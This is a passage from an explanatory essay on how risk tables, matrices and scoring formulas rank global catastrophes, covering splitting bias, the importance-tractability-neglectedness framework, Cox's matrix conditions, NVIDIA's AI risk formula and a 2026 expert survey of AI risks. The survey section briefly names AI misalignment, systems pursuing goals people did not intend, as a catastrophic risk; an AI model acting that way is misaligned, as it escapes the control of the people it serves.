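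Correlation also depends on which risks are in the table. Among the four invented hazards, the scores for likelihood and severity have a correlation of exactly −1, so either column can be worked out from the other. The two are still different concerns, and adding one hazard that was both rare and mild would make the correlation weaker.

A strong correlation is still a good reason to check a pair of criteria. It sometimes arises because people decide whether they like something first and then let that feeling influence every score. Morton and Fasolo attributed this to the "affect heuristic" and hoped that scoring one criterion at a time would reduce it, though they knew of no evidence that it does.

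Research on how the public perceives risk gives the best-known example of correlated criteria. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues developed what is known as the psychometric approach, asking people to rate hazards on characteristics such as how voluntary, new, controllable and deadly they were. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic mapped 81 hazards using ratings of 18 characteristics. Two factors, meaning combinations of characteristics that tend to go together, accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings.

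The first factor, dread, covered hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic, unfairly distributed and dangerous to future generations. Nuclear weapons scored very high on it. The second, unfamiliarity, covered hazards that seemed new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier ordinary people judged it to be, while experts' judgements followed expected annual deaths more closely.

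A table built from these ratings would appear to have 18 criteria but mostly contain information about two. More of the characteristics belonged to dread than to unfamiliarity, so equal weights would favour the hazards that people dread. Criteria that belong to the same factor can still differ in meaning, as "involuntary" and "fatal" do. Hazards such as nuclear weapons may have many of these features at once, or people may be rating every feature from one general feeling about the hazard. Keeping several of the columns could be reasonable in the first case, but in the second the extra columns add almost nothing except weight. The early studies also relied heavily on averages over many raters, which can make the pattern look tidier than it is in any one person's answers.

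### How splitting a criterion increases its weight

A concern can gain weight even when the criteria don't overlap. If a table splits economic damage into lost output and repair costs, the two parts together should weigh as much as the whole did. In experiments, people usually give the parts more total weight than the whole, which researchers call splitting bias.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested how splitting attributes affects their weights, using 3 objectives described by 3, 4, 5 or 6 attributes. The participants were 256 business students in Aachen evaluating a future job, according to the summary in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). They gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail. The effect appeared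 with several ways of asking for weights, but was somewhat smaller when Weber and colleagues inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. They think spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

In a later experiment that Pöyhönen describes, one of two objectives had an average weight of 0.47 when people weighted the objectives directly. When that objective was split into four parts and the other into two, the four parts had a combined average weight of 0.64.

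Some of this may come from how people use numbers. Suppose someone gives 100 points to deaths and 90 to economic damage, so economic damage has 47% of the weight. When economic damage is split into two criteria, the same person gives 100 to deaths, 90 to lost output and 80 to repair costs. Economic damage now has 170 of the 270 points, or 63%. The person has ranked the criteria and chosen round numbers without dividing the original 90 points between the two parts. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen give this kind of explanation in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, arguing that answers mostly reflect the rank of the criteria and that forcing weights to add up to one then distorts them. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest instead that people start from equal weights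 and adjust too little.

The bias isn't universal. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over a large group don't show what any individual did, and that such averages tend towards equal weights anyway. In the experiment above, one participant's weight for the objective barely changed, from 0.77 before the split to 0.79 after it. Their later paper with Vrolijk found that splitting an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it.

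The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to prevent the bias with instruction and training. Most of the students in the study avoided it, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in the group. This is worrying for public consultations, since the residents were the people with something at stake.

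Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy analyses and found that the structure of the criteria could substantially affect the weights. When people weight all criteria at once, dividing a group into more criteria can increase the group's total weight. Marttunen and colleagues also point out that when people weight the main groups first and then divide each group's weight among its members, having more criteria in a group can reduce the weight of each one. For example, if two groups get half the weight each, and one has a single criterion while the other has four, the single criterion gets 50% and the others average 12.5%.

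In both cases, the makers of a table can help by describing each concern in about the same detail. A list with six kinds of harm to people and one entry called "environment" is likely to distort the weights even if no two entries overlap. Pöyhönen also recommends checking during the exercise how people's weights change when the analyst divides a criterion.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

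Philanthropists who compare causes often use three criteria: importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). The framework began at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, developed the framework further with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes an informal version and a strict one, and calls the first two criteria scale and solvability.

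The strict version breaks the good done by an extra dollar into three ratios:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves good done per dollar.

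Hazard S, for example, has 5 million expected deaths, so solving 1% of the problem averts 50,000. The project described earlier costs $5 billion and removes 20% of the risk. If the world already spends $5 billion on S, the project doubles spending. Each 1% increase in spending then costs $50 million and solves 0.2% of the problem, averting 10,000 expected deaths. That is 200,000 per $1 billion, the same figure as before.

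The strict version counts neglect only once, in the third ratio. That ratio is higher when few people work on a problem, because a 1% increase in resources then costs less. The second ratio measures what a *percentage* increase would achieve, so it doesn't count the small budget again.

This separation is cleanest when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Tractability then stays the same as a budget grows, and an extra dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable assumption, and 80,000 Hours also considers them the most likely pattern.

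80,000 Hours turns the ratios into scores by giving two points for every factor of ten. A problem that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. Adding these scores is valid because they are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original ratios. Ordinary labels from 1 to 5 don't have this property. The scores are still rough, and 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less as a close call, even though three points represent a factor of about 30.

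The informal version asks how big, how solvable and how neglected a problem is. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from the 80,000 Hours career guide, measures scale by how many people a problem affects, how severely and for how long. But a problem may affect many people today *because* nobody has worked on it, and it may look solvable because nobody has yet taken the easiest opportunities. A scorer would then count neglect under all three headings. If neglect makes an extra dollar ten times as valuable, it should add two points, but a scorer who adds two points under each heading gives it six, which stands for a factor of a thousand.

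Much smaller errors could change a ranking. P's project does 25% more good per dollar than S's, a difference of only 0.2 points on this scale, so scoring S's project one point too high would put it ahead.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version can double count, but considers it good enough for many situations. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation also tightened its definition of solvability, from a qualitative score to the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. People who prefer the informal questions can hold the other factors fixed, for example by asking how big the problem *would* be if nobody were working on it, as long as they do this for every problem.

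Critics also make a more basic objection to the strict version, that anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the good done per dollar and has no reason to calculate neglectedness. In the example of S, suppose the world actually spends $1 billion. A 1% increase then costs only $10 million, but the $5 billion project is now a 500% increase, so each 1% solves only 0.04% of the problem. The answer is still 200,000 expected deaths averted per $1 billion, because current spending makes no difference once the effect of the project is known.

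Defenders reply that splitting the question into three can make it easier to answer. Few people could say how much good $1,000 would do in technical AI safety research. They may have a better idea of how much is at stake, how much people spend on it, and what twice as many researchers could achieve, and they can check each estimate separately. This defence is fair when there is no specific project to assess. It is weaker when someone can estimate a project's effect directly, because that takes much the same knowledge as estimating what twice as many researchers could achieve.

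A second dispute is about diminishing returns. If people take the best opportunities first, a crowded field offers less to newcomers. But some work, such as developing a vaccine, produces benefits only at the end, and early research may reveal better opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems and exceptions are more likely within organisations. Even so, a large budget is only indirect evidence that people have already taken the good opportunities, and some critics complain that people dismiss climate change merely because it isn't neglected.

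The framework's results also depend on how broadly a problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem such as malaria tends to look better than a broad one such as global health. Someone could even define helping one particular poor person as a separate cause, find that nobody spends anything on it, and call it infinitely neglected. The strict formula doesn't work with a budget of zero, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. It also fails if someone combines the scale of global health with the budget for malaria, because the percentages then refer to different problems.

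In a 2016 criticism listed on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, Michael Dickens argues that people usually fund particular interventions, whereas the framework assesses broad causes. He thinks the framework is useful for a first look, but would replace it with a direct estimate of an intervention's effect once one is possible. That seems right for the invented hazards, where each project has a known cost and effect. A funder choosing which of forty unfamiliar causes to investigate first has no such figures, and could sensibly use the three criteria to draw up a shortlist.

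## Assigning scores: ordered categories and the open-ended top band

Most people who compare risks in a table score each risk on each criterion using a few ordered categories, such as "unlikely" or "severe". They number the categories from 1 to 5, then multiply or add the numbers. Such categories usually form an ordinal scale, so other numbers in the same order would describe the risks just as well but can give a different ranking.

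Suppose one risk scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and another scores 3 on both. The products are 10 and 9, so the first risk ranks higher. If the same five categories are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 instead, the first risk scores 6 × 2 = 12 and the second 4 × 4 = 16, so the second ranks higher even though neither has changed category. Adding the scores doesn't avoid the problem, since the totals are 7 and 6 with the original numbers but 8 for both risks with the new ones.

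Few people would pick those numbers, but *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several other options, including 0 to 4, −2 to 2, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. With the doubling numbers, the first risk again scores higher, by 32 to 16. If the scale starts at 0, every risk in the lowest likelihood category has a product of zero, even if it would kill everyone. If the scale runs from −2 to 2, a very unlikely and trivial risk scores 4, the same as a near-certain disaster.

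Some comparisons come out the same whatever numbers the categories receive, as long as the numbers are positive and rise in order. If one risk is in a higher category than another on either likelihood or severity, and in the same or a higher category on the other criterion, the product of its two scores is larger. A five-by-five grid has 300 pairs of cells, and this rule settles 200 of them. In the other 100 pairs, one cell is higher on likelihood and the other on severity. If the two scales can use different numbers, either cell can be made to rank first. These are often the pairs people need help comparing, such as a frequent small flood and a rare large one.

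On the UK register's likelihood scale, a score of 4 means at least 25 times the chance of a score of 1, but multiplying the scores gives it only four times the weight. Multiplying would be fine if a 4 meant twice as much as a 2.

### NVIDIA's formula

AI developers have started to use this kind of arithmetic. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and they quote a formula that both multiplies and adds ordered scores. It comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, where Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define the risk from a hazard as:

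risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency receives a score from 1 to 4, and each of the other four factors receives 0.5, 1 or 2. For duration, for example, a transient harm scores 0.5, an intermittent one 1 and a permanent one 2. Total scores therefore run from 1 to 64.

One hazard has a high probability (4), causes permanent harm (2), begins gradually (0.5), and is easy to detect (0.5) and localised (0.5), so it scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 10. A second hazard has a medium probability (3), is intermittent (1), begins rapidly (1), and is hard to detect (1) and localised (0.5), so it scores 3 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) = 9. If the labels 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 3, the scores become 32 and 36, and the order reverses. The ranking therefore depends on whether permanent harm counts four times or three times as much as transient harm, and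 it's hard to see what evidence could settle that.

More seriously, the formula leaves out how much harm the hazard does. NVIDIA calls the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", so sudden human extinction and the sudden, permanent loss of one family photograph would both get the maximum score of 4.

Simkin and colleagues argue that because people perceive risks differently, the exact size of a single risk offers little insight, and the relative levels of different risks are much more useful. But arbitrary labels distort those relative levels. Their example also gives a prompt that makes a model generate disinformation a score of 49 before safeguards, which the formula cannot produce. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The 49 may be a placeholder, since they present the example as a template.

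NVIDIA has other safeguards besides the formula. In a separate first assessment, it places any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities in the highest risk category, and an independent committee then has to approve a detailed assessment of the model. NVIDIA also said in that document, which applied from August 2025, that it was not developing frontier models.

*CORTEX* (2025), another proposal for scoring AI risks, multiplies likelihood by impact and then adjusts the result. It bases likelihood on how often a type of incident appears in a database, and emerging risks may score only 1 or 2 out of 5. A new danger can therefore look unlikely mainly because nobody has reported it yet.

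Outsiders can at least check a published formula. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

A risk matrix can do without multiplication because its makers colour each cell directly, but they still have to decide which cells are red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined how well the colours can match the size of a risk, measured as probability multiplied by severity. It found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

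Cox then asked what a sensible matrix would look like, and set three conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them roughly as follows:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Nobody can go from green to red by raising both probability and severity without passing through another colour.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

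The third condition cannot be fully met. The size of a risk is its probability times its severity, so halving the probability and doubling the severity leaves it unchanged, and risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so every such curve cuts through cells instead of following their edges.

A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because one of these curves would pass through the middle of the edge and enter both cells. Some points in the green cell would then lie just above the curve and some in the red cell just below it, so the matrix would contain green risks larger than red ones. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row, where probability goes down to almost zero, or in the left column, where severity does, because the risks there go down to almost zero too.

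Together, the three conditions imply that the whole left column and bottom row must be green, and that the next column and row can't contain any red. This leaves only one colouring for a three-by-three matrix in three colours, with five green cells, three yellow and one red in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

Even a matrix with the correct colours reliably ranks few pairs of hazards. Suppose hazards are spread evenly over the three-by-three grid, so that one ninth are red and five ninths are green. Colour guarantees the right order only when one hazard is red and the other is green, which is true of about 12% of random pairs (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). Real hazards aren't spread evenly, so neither this figure nor Cox's is a measured error rate.

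For catastrophes, Cox's rule about the bottom row matters most. A hazard in the lowest likelihood band has to be green even if it would kill everyone, because the same band includes hazards with almost no chance of happening. An official who colours the "very unlikely but catastrophic" cell red is breaking this rule, though understandably. One solution is to give the lowest band a lower limit, say 0.01%, and add further bands below it, so that a 0.05% chance of extinction doesn't share a cell with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

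### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's example in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each is divided into a low and a high band, here at 0.5. A hazard rates low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

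Now suppose that probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated low, and its product is 0.14. One with a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.035. In this set, every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one. The matrix therefore always puts two hazards with different ratings in the wrong order, while a coin toss would order them correctly half the time.

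Negative correlation is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that people work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes those hazards rarer. The invented hazards P, Q, R and S follow the same pattern.

To see whether this causes trouble in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81. The low-risk category contained risks from 0.003 to 3 on their scale, a thousandfold range. However, no real infection rated low had a higher risk than a real infection rated medium. That error appeared only when they added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low.

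They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case. The test was small, and the severity figures were judgements expressed as powers of ten, with HIV at 100,000 and hepatitis B at 1,000. Still, it suggests that a negative correlation does not always produce the worst result, so each case needs to be checked.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how oil and gas engineers use risk matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) describes how they searched an industry database, found 527 papers, and narrowed these down to 30 that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. Most of these papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells contained smaller risks than some yellow cells.

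They also found that the ranking could depend on which end of the scale was numbered 1. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a less serious one in the other five. Suppose one risk scores 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, another scores 3 and 3, and each risk's scores are multiplied. The products are 8 and 9, so if higher is worse, the second risk ranks first. Reversing the scale changes the first risk's scores to 2 and 4 and leaves the second's unchanged. The products are still 8 and 9, but lower is now worse, so the first risk ranks first.

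Thomas and colleagues varied the boundaries between categories by changing how quickly the bands widened from one to the next. Under most of the scoring systems they tried, a small change could also substantially reorder the risks.

A review of 30 papers on risk matrices found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. Hardly anyone may have tested them, so this doesn't prove that they make decisions worse. A master's thesis on the same papers, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), criticizes the papers for not discussing alternatives to matrices or their pros and cons. But the review deliberately selected papers that promoted matrices, so the omission is less damning than it sounds.

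One kind of matrix in the review put every loss above $20 million in its highest category. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost after the Macondo oil well blew out in 2010, would get the same score as a loss 2,500 times smaller.

### The top category

The top category is the highest severity band, and it usually has no upper limit. This makes range compression especially bad for global catastrophes, because the largest risks all end up in the same band. Suppose a table scores the four invented hazards with the UK likelihood bands and a highest severity band of over 1 million deaths:

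| Hazard | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 million |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 million |
| R | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6.76 million |
| S | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 million |

All four score 5 for severity, so their ranking depends only on likelihood. P ranks first even though it has the fewest expected deaths. Its score is four times that of S, which has five times as many expected deaths.

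Assigning different numbers to the bands can't fix this. P scores higher than Q on likelihood and the same on severity, so it ranks higher under any set of positive numbers that increases from band to band. Raising the weight on severity wouldn't help either, because the table puts 5 million deaths and 8 billion deaths in the same band and so gives them the same score.

Likelihood scales can have an open top too. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the 10-pound spill would get the higher severity rating. The small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much, but it ranks lower in the matrix.

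Governments set their top bands low. Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (CSS, 2023) reviewed nine national assessments, covering pandemics, nuclear accidents, electricity shortages, severe space weather and volcanic eruptions. According to Boyd and Wilson, Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had upper impact categories roughly as large as the impact of COVID-19, and that the pandemic had exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the assessments. Even the Swiss and Dutch scales would put COVID-19 and something much worse in the same top category. COVID-19 killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected, so a much worse pandemic isn't hard to imagine.

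### A survey of 24 AI risks

A survey published in June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition of the top band. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

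The experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, according to how likely each seemed over the next five years, instead of choosing one score. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm meant a higher toll, up to 1 million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy.

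If governments and companies took no extra measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. These were the five most severe risks without extra measures:

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
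| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The first column is an average of ordinal labels, so it treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. A risk certain to cause substantial harm would average 3, and so would one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. This may be why false information is in the top five and AI misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals people didn't intend) is not. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm.

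If a catastrophic outcome is treated as at least 100 times as bad as a severe one, and each lower level as less bad still, competition no longer ties for first place. It ranks below the centralisation of power, whatever chances the experts gave to the lower levels. This doesn't show that the experts were confident about that order, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two risks overlap widely.

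The thresholds are uneven. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial limit for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but a pilot showed that some risks already cost more than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion but left the severe band unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion has no category. Treating the two catastrophic thresholds, 1 million deaths and $100 billion, as equally bad also implies that a death is as bad as a loss of $100,000, which is very low by most governments' standards. A 20% chance of "catastrophic" harm could therefore mostly be a chance of an expensive disaster that kills few people. In the other direction, Saeri and colleagues point out that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

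They compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe much more strictly, for instance as 800 million deaths. Those tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap. But the survey doesn't show how its 21.5% divides between disasters that kill a million people and disasters that kill everyone.

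The risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it from the separate figures.

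They also caution that the 10% line is only a reference level, and that small changes to the severity thresholds could move individual risks across it. The experts were AI risk specialists, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and those who volunteered may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level. The survey also didn't cover how easy each risk would be to reduce, so its ranking can't show where money would do the most good.

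Asking for a spread of probabilities was still better than asking for a single score, because readers can attach their own values to the lower levels and recalculate the ranking. To value the top level, though, they have to guess how bad a typical catastrophe in it would be.

### Logarithmic bands

The usual remedy for range compression is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one below, such as ten times. Levine recommended logarithmic scales of this kind in 2012, according to Vatanpour and colleagues. Ten tenfold bands cover the range from one death to 8 billion. The top band on a scale of deaths doesn't have to be open-ended, because a hazard can't kill more people than exist.

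Adding scores on such a scale multiplies the underlying quantities, as with 80,000 Hours' scores. In the table below, each score is the power of ten at the bottom of its band. For example, 5 million deaths fall between 10⁶ and 10⁷ and score 6, and a 20% chance falls between 10⁻¹ and 1 and scores −1. R and S each have two possible outcomes, which are listed in separate rows.

| Outcome | Chance | Score | Deaths | Score | Total |
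|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | −1 | 5 million | 6 | 5 |
| Q | 2% | −2 | 500 million | 8 | 6 |
| R, milder | 0.72% | −3 | 50 million | 7 | 4 |
| R, extinction | 0.08% | −4 | 8 billion | 9 | 5 |
| S, milder | 0.05% | −4 | 2 billion | 9 | 5 |
| S, extinction | 0.05% | −4 | 8 billion | 9 | 5 |

Adding the totals for a hazard's two outcomes would multiply the outcomes together, so each total first has to be converted back to an ordinary number. This gives 10⁵ + 10⁵, or 200,000, for S; 10⁴ + 10⁵, or 110,000, for R; 100,000 for P; and 1 million for Q. These figures are too low, because they use the bottom of every band, and the resulting order is Q, S, R, P. The true order is Q, R, S, P, so the only mistake is to swap R and S, which differ by about a third, whereas the old scale put P first.

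This result is partly luck. Because the probability and death bands each span a factor of ten, each total covers a hundredfold range of expected deaths. A total of 5 could mean anything from 100,000 to nearly 10 million expected deaths, and a total of 6 anything from 1 million to nearly 100 million. These ranges overlap, so for single outcomes the totals guarantee the right order only when they differ by two or more. The bands cause this error, and using exact logarithms avoids it. Q then scores −1.7 for probability and 8.7 for deaths, and its total of 7 means exactly 10 million expected deaths.

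Bands still make sense when nobody can justify an estimate more precise than "between 0.1% and 1%". They work badly near a boundary if something expensive depends on the total. The international safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, adds three roughly logarithmic scores and uses the total to set how strict the development process must be. Krisper says that lowering a borderline score by one step can halve the development effort, which gives the company a reason to argue for the lower score.

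More bands also won't help if people avoid the ones at the ends. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, found evidence in industry data that likelihood scores cluster towards the middle of the scale. Krisper suggests that adding a more extreme category than the scale needs can be reasonable, so that people will use the one below it. A scale of deaths that already reaches extinction can't have a more extreme category, so it is probably better to ask for the number of deaths first and assign the band afterwards.

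Extinction also needs its own row or category, even though 2 billion and 8 billion deaths are in the same tenfold band. In the last two rows of the table, the outcome with survivors and the one with none have the same total. Unless the table separates these outcomes, someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the number of deaths alone would make it can't express that view.

### Warnings based on probability forecasts

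Weather services have a different remedy that keeps the coloured grid. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology ask the forecaster for a probability at every level of severity instead of one mark on the grid. The levels are nested, so "moderate or worse" includes everything that counts as "severe or worse".

In the example of heavy rain in Sydney, the three levels are more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in 24 hours. The boundaries between the probability bands are 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the service issues the highest warning among the marked cells.

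Without nested levels, a more threatening forecast can produce a weaker warning. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, counted separately. All three chances are below the 10% threshold, so there is no warning. A second forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, triggers a yellow warning. The first forecast is more threatening, because it has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Nested levels count that 27%, so the first forecast also triggers a warning. Under Taggart and Wilke's rules, a warning can never become weaker because a hazard becomes more likely or more severe.

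The same idea works for the four invented hazards. Suppose a government investigates any hazard that meets at least one of these conditions:

- at least a 10% chance of more than 1 million deaths
- at least a 1% chance of more than 100 million deaths
- at least a 0.01% chance of extinction

P meets the first, Q the second, and R and S the third. If the government looked only at R's typical outcome, a 0.72% chance of 50 million deaths, R would meet none of them. The rule prevents a mild typical outcome from hiding a much worse one, but it doesn't rank the four hazards, and somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

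Taggart and Wilke also give a way to score forecasters against what happened, which rewards those who give accurate probabilities and follow the rules. A weather service can use this to improve because it issues many forecasts and soon learns whether it rained, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

### Matrices as a first filter

Few defenders of risk matrices claim that the matrices measure risk precisely. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that they help people in a workshop stay on the subject, set more consistent priorities and focus on the most serious risks. Talbot adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, and accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues also think that matrices can start a useful discussion, if people treat the results sceptically and don't base the decision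 on the colours alone.

Krisper would replace matrices altogether with ranges, probability distributions and simulations. This is surely right when a government is dividing billions of pounds among well-studied hazards. It seems excessive for a hospital manager with sixty minor risks and an afternoon to discuss them, and a matrix could save a lot of work as a first filter. Governments can also publish both a matrix and numerical estimates. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* (2025) includes a risk matrix and a chart of expected losses in francs per year, in which pandemics and electricity shortages have by far the largest losses.

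A filter works only if the risks it removes are small. For ordinary hazards, a green cell often contains nothing worse than a rare accident with limited damage. For global catastrophes, Cox's conditions require the whole bottom row to be green, so a filter that drops green risks would drop a small chance of extinction along with the trivial risks. An organisation that wants to keep its matrix could still require a numerical estimate for any hazard able to kill more than 100 million people, whatever its colour. Q, R and S would qualify, and P would probably pass the ordinary filter because it is fairly likely.

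## Estimating probabilities for unprecedented events

Requiring a number for any hazard that could kill more than 100 million people helps only if someone can supply it. The four invented hazards have exact probabilities by assumption. For real hazards, there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so people infer the probabilities from geology, astronomy, models and expert opinion, usually in a different mixture for each hazard.

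### Records, models and judgement

Records are most useful for natural hazards. Geologists date old craters and ash layers, astronomers track the objects that pass near Earth, and both can turn what they find into a rate. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, report that an asteroid or comet about 3 kilometres across hits Earth roughly once every 10 million years, and that a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, happens about once every 15,000 years. (This is the RAND study that the US Congress ordered in 2022.)

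A short record can miss a rare event. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid with a 0.4% chance of striking in any year. A century of observations has about a 67% chance of including no strike, in which case an analyst who counted only strikes would put the rate too low. Counting near misses helps, but no record can contain an event that would have prevented people from existing to study it, however likely that event was. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow, and most estimates ignore it.

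Researchers often estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by breaking it into steps that have happened before. For example, to estimate the chance that influenza research causes a pandemic, two groups considered the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected and the chance that biosecurity fails. They used the same model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. If they disagreed equally about both steps, their estimates for each step differed by a factor of at least 3,000.

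Other models extrapolate from small events to large ones. Researchers have assumed, for instance, that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. They can fit a curve to small attacks and use it to estimate the chance of an enormous one, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Climate scientists have far more detailed models, but they didn't design most of them to study catastrophes, so an extreme result may be a sign of real danger or a failure of the model.

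The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. About 45% of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion.

### One column, several kinds of number

The likelihood column in the RAND study's summary table shows how awkward the mixture is:

| Hazard | Likelihood entry | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet | once in about 10 million years | an impact that devastates the whole world |
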